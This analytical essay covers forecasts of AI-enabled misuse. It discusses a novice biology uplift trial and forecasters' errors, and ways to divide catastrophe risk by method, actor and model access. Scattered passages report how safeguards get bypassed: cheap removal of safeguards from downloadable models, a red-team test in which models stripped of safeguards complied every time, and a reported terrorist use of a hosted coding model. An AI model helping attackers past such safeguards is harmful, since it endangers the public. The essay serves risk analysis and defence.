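*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

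Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher or written procedures. Three of the five tasks were core tasks, which represented the main stages of making a virus and used low-risk materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

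Five of the 76 people without AI did so (6.6%), and four of the 77 with it (5.2%).

While the trial was running, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect predictions of the result. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table compares their median forecasts with the result and with the rates the trial's planners had assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

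| Source | Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Superforecasters came closest to both success rates. But uplift is the difference that AI makes, and on the ratio the virologists came closest. They seem to have overestimated how easily beginners would manage the tasks at all, with or without AI. (A ratio of two medians is a rough guide, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.)

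The trial shows clearly that the forecasters underestimated how hard the work is for beginners. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would still have been only 0.4%. The trial doesn't settle whether the forecasters were also wrong about how much AI helps. Hong and colleagues' 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' 2.3. Hong and colleagues also calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

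Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though their interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### What the surprise did to the outbreak forecast

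The forecasters' median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after Parry and colleagues told them the result. That may seem a small change for a result that surprised most of them, and it was smaller than their other forecasts would suggest. Asked to imagine a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, they had put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if about 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. By those figures, a drop in the success rate from 25% to 5% divides the risk by 2.3. The actual success rate was 5.2% and they had expected 27%, a gap of about the same size, but they divided the risk by only 1.5.

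The comparison is loose because the hypothetical trial used newer models and not everyone answered both surveys. Still, the result resembles that of the 2025 biorisk study, where experts also seemed to change their forecasts less than their conditional forecasts implied.

A modest update also makes sense because the outbreak question covers laboratory accidents and trained scientists as well as beginners with chatbots. If AI-assisted beginners accounted for a third of the original 0.3%, ruling them out would lower the forecast only to 0.2%. The forecasters did cut their estimates of beginners' ability to make a virus considerably more than their estimates of the chance of an outbreak.

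Luca Righetti, one of the trial's researchers, writes in a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026) that recording predictions beforehand gave the result a useful reference point. He adds that the result settled a major disagreement about how well beginners do without AI, so a later trial that finds uplift of, say, 15 percentage points will be easier to interpret. Righetti wants such trials every six months. This one cost $1.9 million, but he thinks the shortage of people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than money.

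### The missed virology date

The 2025 biorisk panel made the opposite error. Most of its members expected AI to match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. Within months of the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached a second milestone, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, earlier than the panel expected. Most members had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

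Forecasters therefore underestimated how well the models would do on a test and overestimated how much they would help in a laboratory. Both errors apply to o3, which was among the models that Active Site's participants could use. Many of the biorisk experts who raised their epidemic forecasts for a model this good presumably assumed that a high score would translate into practical help. A few months later, beginners could use such a model without its filters, but no more of them finished the work than beginners without AI models.

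A warning sign chosen for a forecasting question should be as close as possible to the harm. The experts expected to learn more from the virology test, which raised their estimate of the risk fivefold, than Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected to learn from a trial in which 25% succeed, which raised theirs 2.3-fold. In hindsight, the test was the worse guide to what a beginner could do. Value of information measures how much people expect to learn, and they can be wrong about that too.

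### Evidence of uplift since the trial

Results on a computer are quite different from results at the bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners biological problems that needed no laboratory. Those with AI models easily outperformed those with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

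The people using the AI seem to be a bottleneck even there. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that individual experts averaged 22% on the virology test. Beginners with AI scored 28%, about half the 55% to 61% that the latest models scored on their own. The review suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Forecasters interested in users more dangerous than beginners should ask for a trial of such people. Righetti also wants studies of whether AI helps teams of experts, which he expects to be much harder to run.

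In November, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reported on the conversations Active Site's participants had with the models. The mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, and they struggled with poorly written questions. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only thing holding the beginners back, and a repeat of the trial could find more uplift.

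After seeing the first result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters did not expect success rates to rise much. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They seem to have relied too heavily on the first result, especially since they had just misjudged it and people in their field tend to underestimate AI. Active Site intends to repeat the trial, which should test the forecast.

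### Near-term results from the 2022 tournament

The large tournament on threats to humanity included 172 questions, of which 38 had settled when the Forecasting Research Institute scored them. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of four questions about how well AI would do on tests and in a mathematics contest.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
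| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 after three years, whereas it takes centuries to tell two small probabilities apart. But one mistake about the speed of AI progress would make all four forecasts worse, so the results are not independent and the real figure is much lower. I still think they are solid evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. They aren't evidence for the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe, which also depend on what people do with AI.

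The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Because the same people had been too cautious about another technology, no single correction would have fixed their forecasts.

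Over all 38 questions, individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was probably a little better than assuming no change, but it did not beat the trend. An organiser should therefore score both rules alongside the panel on every short-run question, because a panel that can't beat the trend on AI test scores hasn't shown that its judgement adds anything there.

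Other questions settle in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Does the skill carry over?

The hope is that forecasters who do well on short-run questions will also be more trustworthy on catastrophes. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions with known outcomes and picked out the top 15, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Before learning the trial's result, this group had a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all 77 forecasters. Afterwards, its median was 0.10%, compared with 0.2% for everyone who answered the second survey.

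The best forecasters were somewhat less worried, but the gap is small compared with the wide spread within the group, and it may not reflect skill. Two-thirds of the group were superforecasters, who also gave lower probabilities of catastrophe than experts in the 2022 tournament. If most of the 12 questions depended on how well beginners would do, anyone who expected beginners to struggle would have scored well on most of them, so the ranking may reflect something closer to one lucky or skilful judgement than twelve separate ones.

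In the 2022 tournament, a broader test, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of catastrophe. This shows that accurate and inaccurate forecasters hold similar views about catastrophe, not that skill doesn't transfer. Both groups will therefore be about equally right or wrong, and a client gains little by dropping the less accurate forecasters. For a programme that is worthwhile only if the yearly risk exceeds 0.6%, forecasts of 0.18% and 0.3% lead to the same decision.

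Short-run tests are more useful for judging the individual steps of a long-run forecast than the forecast as a whole. If a virologist predicted the trial badly, their estimate of how many beginners could make a virus should probably count for less, even if nobody can check their view of the overall risk.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such steps can make the final probability reliable, at least for human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, first published in 2024), they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can use physics and counts of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will come. Extinction by AI has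 no similar cases and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor argue nobody can check against a record.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who is equally good but never gives a probability below 1%, each forecasting a separate set of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster came out ahead.

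That example is less damning than it sounds, because its design makes the difference between the two forecasters hard to detect. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, and because the forecasters answer separate questions, luck obscures the difference in their scores. If both answered the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, roughly 1,100 questions would be enough to tell them apart under the logarithmic score. An organiser can therefore catch someone who exaggerates small risks. The stronger half of the argument is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and the evidence from the trial and the tournament does not refute this.

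Their other argument is about legitimacy. A government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting the release of open-weight models, owes them reasons they could accept, and "a forecaster said 5%" is not such a reason. They also expect forecasts to err on the high side, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

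Forecasts of misuse are easier to defend than forecasts of extinction, because past attacks offer some similar cases and a laboratory trial can change forecasters' minds. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that little evidence could change a forecast of extinction. They also criticize the extinction forecasts because the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed so widely, with a factor of at least 100 between the upper quartile of one group and the lower quartile of the other. Misuse forecasts do no better by that standard, since the middle half of Parry and colleagues' outbreak forecasts spanned a factor of 200.

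Aryeh Englander replied in a comment on the original essay, on the site then called AI Snake Oil, that if the forecasts are as unreliable as the two say, they also can't be confident in their claim, made in the same essay, that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and Englander would add that the policies should also help if the risk is high. His objection seems right, and it weakens their conclusion more than their premises. An unvalidated forecast of 0.3% isn't enough to justify either an expensive restriction or doing nothing.

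Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, where past accuracy is some evidence of reliability, provided the milestone means what people take it to mean. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. They agreed with the number but thought it mattered little for policy, because the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They would prefer forecasts of measurable effects on people's work or on military spending. According to the introduction AI as Normal Technology added to the essay in 2026, Narayanan considers the LEAP panel, which he advises, extremely valuable.

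## Forecasting which methods attackers would use

Suppose a government accepts a forecast that catastrophic misuse of AI has a 2% chance of happening in the next five years. To choose between stockpiling vaccines and protecting power grids, it needs to know how the 2% divides among methods. It also helps to know how the risk divides between groups and lone attackers, because police can watch a known group more easily than a stranger working alone. The split between attackers who use a company's service and those who download a model matters too, because the company can cut off a customer but can't recall a downloaded model.

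### Boxes that add up

An organiser can divide the event by method (biological, chemical, cyber or other), by actor (state, group or individual) and by access to AI (a model that anyone can download, or one that a company hosts and controls). The probabilities in each division add up to the total only if every possible event belongs in exactly one category, so the organiser needs rules for unclear cases. If attackers combine two methods, the event can go to the one that does more damage. If a government secretly pays a gang, the organiser could copy the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, which treated attackers as non-state unless they were directly and officially affiliated with a government, as Williams explains in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. If two attacks happen within the five years, only the first should count.

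The table shows how one forecaster might divide the 2%. The numbers are invented.

| Method | State | Group | Individual | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 0.08% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.5% |
| Chemical | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Cyber | 0.40% | 0.55% | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Other | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.4% |
| Total | 0.60% | 1.05% | 0.35% | 2.0% |

Splitting each of these 12 boxes by access to AI makes 24 boxes, which average 0.08% each. People are reluctant to enter numbers that small, so their answers would probably add up to more than the 2% total. Asking for the total first and then for shares of it is easier. This forecaster would say that half of the risk is cyber and a quarter is biological, and people handle numbers that size much better.

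The organiser should ask for each actor's share separately for each method. States account for 30% of the total here, and applying that share to the 1.0% for cyberattacks would give 0.3%, but the forecaster's estimate is 0.4%. The same calculation for individuals would give 0.175%, more than three times the forecaster's estimate of 0.05%.

### How overlapping boxes inflate the total

Suppose the organiser had also added boxes for "attack on infrastructure" and "attack by a state". The same forecaster gives an attack on infrastructure a 0.8% chance, but 0.7 percentage points of that come from cyberattacks, which the cyber box already covers.

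| Box | Exclusive boxes | Overlapping boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chemical | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cyber | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Attack on infrastructure | not offered | 0.8% |
| Attack by a state | not offered | 0.6% |
| Other | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Sum | 2.0% | 3.2% |

The sum rises by 60% although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

Samotsvety published a list with overlaps of this kind. Its forecasters estimated the chance that each of 16 causes would kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. They noted that one event could count under several causes. For example, an AI-invented biological weapon used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and third world war. The probabilities add up to about 98%, or 86% without the 12% for a third world war, which the 23% for war already includes. If the remaining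 causes were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 61%, and the overlaps make it lower still. The list is fine for comparing causes, but adding up its probabilities greatly overstates the overall risk.

### Why "other" deserves its own forecast

The third-highest figure on Samotsvety's list, 21%, was for "the unexpected", meaning anything the forecasters had not listed, even though they had tried to list everything that could go wrong. Forecasters of AI misuse could easily make the mistake of leaving almost no probability for "other" methods, because AI companies and government institutes mainly test for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

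Conventional violence is the obvious candidate for that box. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI could help militants learn to use captured weapons, and that each successful attack would bring them more weapons. There is now some evidence of this. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram, who described using major AI systems since 2023 to fight more effectively. The interviewer adds that none of these cases has reached the scale of a mass-casualty catastrophe.

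In May 2026, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* still found limited evidence that AI significantly improves terrorists' operations, and argued that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The interviews with former fighters weaken the claim that evidence is limited, although the fighters may exaggerate. They fit the claim about terrorists' preferences quite well, since a chatbot is cheap and the weapons were ordinary.

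The probability given to "other" should depend on the death threshold. Conventional attacks have often killed 50 people, but an attack that kills 100,000 would almost have to be biological or nuclear, or part of a war. A panel that gives "other" the same share at both thresholds has probably overlooked this difference.

### What the LEAP panel expects

In its 2026 LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute ranked the likely causes of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, which the table lists in order. Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks are together at the top, and transport accidents and deliberate weaponisation are together at the bottom.

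| Cause | Is it misuse? |
| --- | --- |
| AI errors in critical infrastructure | No, these are accidents |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if people order the attack |
| Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems | Yes, if people deliberately use them to kill on that scale; no, if they malfunction |
| Transport accidents | No |
| Deliberate weaponisation of AI | Yes |

The low ranking of deliberate weaponisation doesn't show that the panel thinks misuse is a minor part of the risk. Hackers who use AI to shut down a power grid have weaponised it, but a forecaster could reasonably call this a cyberattack. Some of the military cases are also misuse.

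The ranking also reflects how many forecasters named each cause, not how likely they thought it was. Suppose 70 out of 100 people name infrastructure errors and give them a 5% chance, while 20 name weaponisation and give it 30%. If everyone else gives zero, the average forecast is 3.5% for infrastructure errors and 6% for weaponisation, so the group rates weaponisation as more likely even though fewer people named it. LEAP could fix both problems by asking each member to divide 100 points among mutually exclusive causes.

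### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out what led to it. In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center ran one that imagined the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, which they defined as causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Because this definition is limited to terrorism, it probably leaves out extortion gangs that only want money and most attacks by states. It covers part of the group and individual columns of the boxes above.

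Casper, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that AI capabilities eventually spread widely and that "something's eventually going to happen". He saw credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He was more confident about cyberattacks than about biological and chemical ones, where there is less open research and no major incident so far.

The paper expects attackers to use a downloadable model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one, because a company that hosts a model can filter requests, monitor conversations and block suspicious users. These measures work well together, but few of them are possible once people have downloaded a model. By one estimate, removing a downloadable model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most. The same source said that a search of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, finds 15,000 whose safeguards have already been removed.

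A test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism supports him. The group put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Downloadable and hosted models scored about the same, but models stripped of their safeguards failed every time. One downloadable model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3 after its safeguards were removed. The score measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could act on it.

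Terrorists' use of AI so far points more towards hosted models. The former Boko Haram members described using major frontier systems, and the same article mentions that Yemen's Houthi movement used Claude Code, a hosted product, for weapons software. Many individual requests look harmless, which makes them hard for a company to refuse. This doesn't contradict Casper, who was discussing a much larger attack, but a forecaster shouldn't assign nearly all of the risk to downloadable models.

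### How to divide the risk by access

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of access, from fully hosted models, through releases with conditions attached, to unrestricted downloads. The organiser can still sort models into two kinds by counting a model as hosted if anyone other than the attacker could have cut off access to it during the preparations. The forecast question also needs answer options for attackers who used both kinds and for cases where investigators never find out which kind was used.

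Forecasters should judge hosted and downloadable models by different standards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a hosted model's danger depends on what it does as deployed, with refusals and monitoring in place, while a downloadable model's danger depends on the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after further training. A downloadable model can therefore become dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a hosted one.

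For cyberattacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assumes that releasing a model for download causes twice the harm of offering it to the public as a hosted service. It assumes that offering the model only to vetted customers causes between 0.1% and 9% of the harm, with the higher figure for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. The authors chose these values themselves and present them as targets for auditors to check.

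Even if the factor of two were right, downloadable models could account for less than two-thirds of attacks, because Casper says they trail hosted ones by about six months. For example, a hosted model might have a dangerous ability from January and a downloadable one from July. If the hosted model causes one unit of harm a month and the downloadable one causes two, each causes 12 units by the end of the year, so the downloadable model's share is half.

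### Multiplying the stages of an attack

Forecasters can also build up the probability for one method from its parts. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, each with a particular attacker, target and type of attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to state espionage. For each kind,

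yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In a hypothetical example, 200 gangs that each make ten attempts a year, succeed 8% of the time and do $2 million of damage per success would cause $320 million of harm a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 30%, the harm would nearly triple, because the factors multiply and 1.3⁴ is about 2.86. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor drove the increase across their scenarios.

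The researchers first estimated each factor for a world without useful AI, using incident reports and expert reviews. Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, would change as AI solved harder tasks in two hacking tests. A language model playing five different experts did the same for all nine scenarios. With the best AI of late 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without useful AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which excluded the worst outcomes.

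On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues advise against using the numbers for decisions yet. In their model, attackers have full access to the AI and defences do not improve.

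Such models estimate average harm, not the chance of a catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, but $50 billion of that comes from common, low-skill attacks. A client who wants to know the chance of a single billion-dollar attack needs a separate estimate of how often damage reaches that size. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling these rare extremes directly.

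### When the stages depend on each other

An attacker has to pass several stages to succeed, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one. This product is exact if each number is the chance for attackers who have passed every earlier stage, but people often estimate the chance for a typical attacker instead.

Suppose an attack has five stages. Half of the attackers are skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and pass each 30% of the time. The average chance of passing any one stage is 60%, and 0.6⁵ is 7.8%. But the true success rate is

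½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.3⁵ = 29.6%,

almost four times as high. Unskilled attackers mostly drop out early, so those who reach the later stages are nearly all skilled. The correct chances for the five stages are 60%, 75%, 84%, 88% and 89%.

Murray and colleagues asked experts to assume success at the previous stage. This is enough in an attack with a fixed order, because nobody reaches the previous stage without passing the earlier ones. But an expert who forgets the earlier successes might say 75% for every stage after the first, and multiplying the estimates would then give 19%. Each estimate would be the right answer to a slightly different question. The organiser could avoid this error by asking for separate estimates for skilled and unskilled attackers.

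Dependence between stages can also make the product of their probabilities too high. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of two stages, but success at the first alerts the defenders and cuts the chance at the second to 20%, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, not 25%. Leaving out alternative routes makes the estimate too low. If an attacker can get through a stage by either of two independent routes, with chances of 40% and 30%, the chance of passing it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

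*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives an example in which multiplying the probabilities of an attack's stages produces a figure far below a direct measurement. The probabilities for its eight stages of an attack on a company's network multiply to 8.4%. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview through a complete simulated attack, the model finished it in 6 of 10 trials, or 60%. With only ten trials, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, but even its lower end is about three times the 8.4% figure.

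The paper leaves the gap as an open question. Dependence between the stages could explain some of it, and so could the stage estimates, which came from a study of ransomware, a different kind of attack. The test used a simulated company, so 60% may be too high for actual crime. Two months earlier, the best models had completed none of their trials, so stage estimates can also be out of date.

The chance of a catastrophe also depends on whether attempts succeed independently of one another. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes is one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Now suppose every attempt relies on the same weakness, which has a 10% chance of existing, and each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding if the weakness exists. The expected number is still one,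 but the chance of any catastrophe is only 10%, because about ten would happen if the weakness exists and none if it doesn't. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published work on AI risk tends to overlook dependence between events. They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing what each probability depends on.

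### Forecasts that could help attackers

The organisers of the 2022 tournament collected only numerical forecasts of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens and kept both topics out of the team discussions. Teams did debate narrower questions and write up their arguments, some of which the post quotes in general terms. According to Williams, these questions included attacks by states and by non-state actors that kill 1,000 or 100,000 people. The organisers therefore seem to have worried less about numbers, or about biological weapons as a topic, than about written arguments on how the largest attacks might happen.

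The detail behind a forecast seems the right thing to worry about. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a quarter of the risk is biological, but a written explanation of why most attempts would fail could save them months. A table estimating the chance of success at each stage reveals almost as much, because the lowest number marks the hardest obstacle.

Publishing detailed forecasts is less dangerous for cyberattacks than for biological or chemical attacks. Criminals attack computer systems every day and already know their weaknesses, while biological and chemical attackers have very little experience to draw on, so they would learn more from a forecast. Cyber defenders can use the estimates to decide what to protect. Murray and colleagues also argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

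**Private panels.** A private panel can discuss anything, but it will probably be smaller than a public one, and its members are more likely to share the same training and make the same mistakes. The formula for the error of an average of AI forecasts, σ × √(r + (1 − r)/n), also applies to people. With invented correlations, the average of 40 public forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors would have an error of 0.47σ. For a private panel of ten with a correlation of 0.5, the error would be 0.74σ, or 58% larger. Outsiders also can't point out mistakes in reasoning they never see. The organiser can recover some of the loss by adding a few members from other fields and paying one of them to argue against the majority.

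**Coarse categories.** Publishing a single figure for biological and chemical attacks hides which the panel thinks is more likely. In the first table, that figure would be 0.6%. A reader who split it evenly would put chemical attacks at three times the forecaster's estimate and biological attacks 40% below it, and might buy the wrong equipment. A panel that forecasts only in coarse categories may also overlook some possibilities and give too low a total. The panel should therefore forecast in detail and publish only the sums, so that readers get less detail but the forecast itself doesn't suffer.

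Delaying publication of a forecast helps if defenders use the time to close the gap that it reveals. Otherwise it only postpones the danger. The delay doesn't make the panel's own forecast less accurate, but readers get an old number. If the risk doubles every year, a forecast published a year late gives half the current risk. Other panels also can't learn from the forecast until it is published. The organiser can at least publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast on the day the panel makes it, which proves later that nobody changed the numbers.

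For biological and chemical misuse, the best compromise is probably a private panel that works in detail and immediately publishes the total and the broad shares. It can release its reasons later if defenders have dealt with the weaknesses they describe, though some should stay private permanently. For cyberattacks, most stage estimates can be public from the start, except those about a specific unfixed weakness. A public market on methods would be a poor choice in either case, because attackers could profit from it as well as learn from it.

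## Stating how governments and companies are assumed to respond

A panel that keeps its reasoning about biological attacks private can still publish what it assumed governments and AI companies would do, because those assumptions reveal very little to an attacker. Readers need them because an unconditional forecast, such as the biosecurity experts' 0.3% a year, averages over everything governments and companies might do, weighted by how likely each forecaster thinks each response is. Those weights are guesses about politics, and few forecasters write them down. Even the Delphi study, which named two scenarios, did not specify which policies they contained.

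### Before, between and during attacks

To prevent attacks, AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, firms that make DNA to order check customers and their orders, and police arrest plotters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) separates safeguards in the AI system from "societal" ones outside it, such as supply-chain security and regulation. Forecasters should also separate the two, because different people control them. A company can tighten its own filters in a week, but only governments can require every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

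Governments may also adopt rules in response to a smaller attack. Suppose the yearly risk of a large epidemic is 0.3%, each year brings a 20% chance of a smaller attack, and the rules that follow cut the yearly risk to 0.1%. The risk over ten years is then about 1.9%, compared with 3% if governments never react. If the rules arrived five years later, it would be about 2.7%. In the written reasons that the LEAP panel gave the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it leaves less time for policy to adapt.

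Containment, which begins once an attack is under way, can determine whether the event crosses the threshold in the question. Suppose the threshold is 100,000 deaths, and a pathogen kills 1% of the people it infects, has infected 1,000 people when doctors notice it, and doubles its total infections every week. Without containment, it will infect 10 million people and reach the threshold in a little over 13 weeks. If quarantines and vaccines stop the spread after ten weeks, about 10,000 people die and the question resolves as "no".

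A forecast of 0.3% a year could come from someone who sees a 1% chance of an attack causing an outbreak and trusts governments to contain 70% of outbreaks, or from someone who sees a 3% chance and trusts them to contain 90%. A police chief would want to know which, since the second person expects three times as many of these attacks.

### What the 2025 biorisk study found about safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its biorisk panel to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus, and then to forecast the risk in 2028 with and without a set of safeguards. In the 50% scenario, the safeguards lowered the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. In the 10% scenario, they also brought the risk back close to the baseline.

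The institute's headline mentions two safeguards. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, and the law would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The fuller description adds that frontier models, the most capable ones, would have to be proprietary, so nobody could download them, and that the major economies, not just one country, would require the screening.

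The ban on downloads matters a great deal because users can remove jailbreak protection from a model they have downloaded. The 0.4% estimate makes most sense if the ban comes before the first downloadable model with this ability.

By late 2026 much of this had only been proposed. In June, AI chief executives signed an open letter calling for synthetic-DNA orders to be screened, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. A Belfer Center report recommends that the United States require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), including private ones, which suggests that current rules leave gaps. Downloadable models are still plentiful. A client who uses the 0.4% assumes several changes in law in more than one country within about a year.

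The 1.25% estimate may also include a guess about safeguards, because it was conditional only on what non-experts could do. For example, an expert who thought the safeguard package was 30% likely and put the risk with it at 0.4% would have to put the risk without it at about 1.6% to reach 1.25% overall. An organiser who wants an estimate of the risk without safeguards has to ask for it explicitly.

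### Two forecasters who agree about misuse

Suppose two forecasters accept both of the study's figures, reading 1.25% as the risk without the safeguards. One thinks governments and companies have a 10% chance of adopting them in time, and the other thinks 90%. Each one's overall forecast is

chance of safeguards × 0.4% + (1 − chance of safeguards) × 1.25%.

The pessimist about politics estimates a 1.17% chance of an AI-assisted epidemic, and the optimist estimates 0.49%. They agree about viruses, terrorists and AI, so the gap comes from their views on politics. A reader who saw only the totals would wrongly attribute it to one of those other subjects, and an organiser who had the two forecasters debate laboratory skills would not be addressing their disagreement.

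Neither total is much use to a government deciding whether to adopt the safeguards, because the totals differ in what they assume about that decision. The government needs the risk estimates with and without the safeguards. If a catastrophe would kill 100,000 people, the 0.85-percentage-point difference between them is 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion at $10 million per death.

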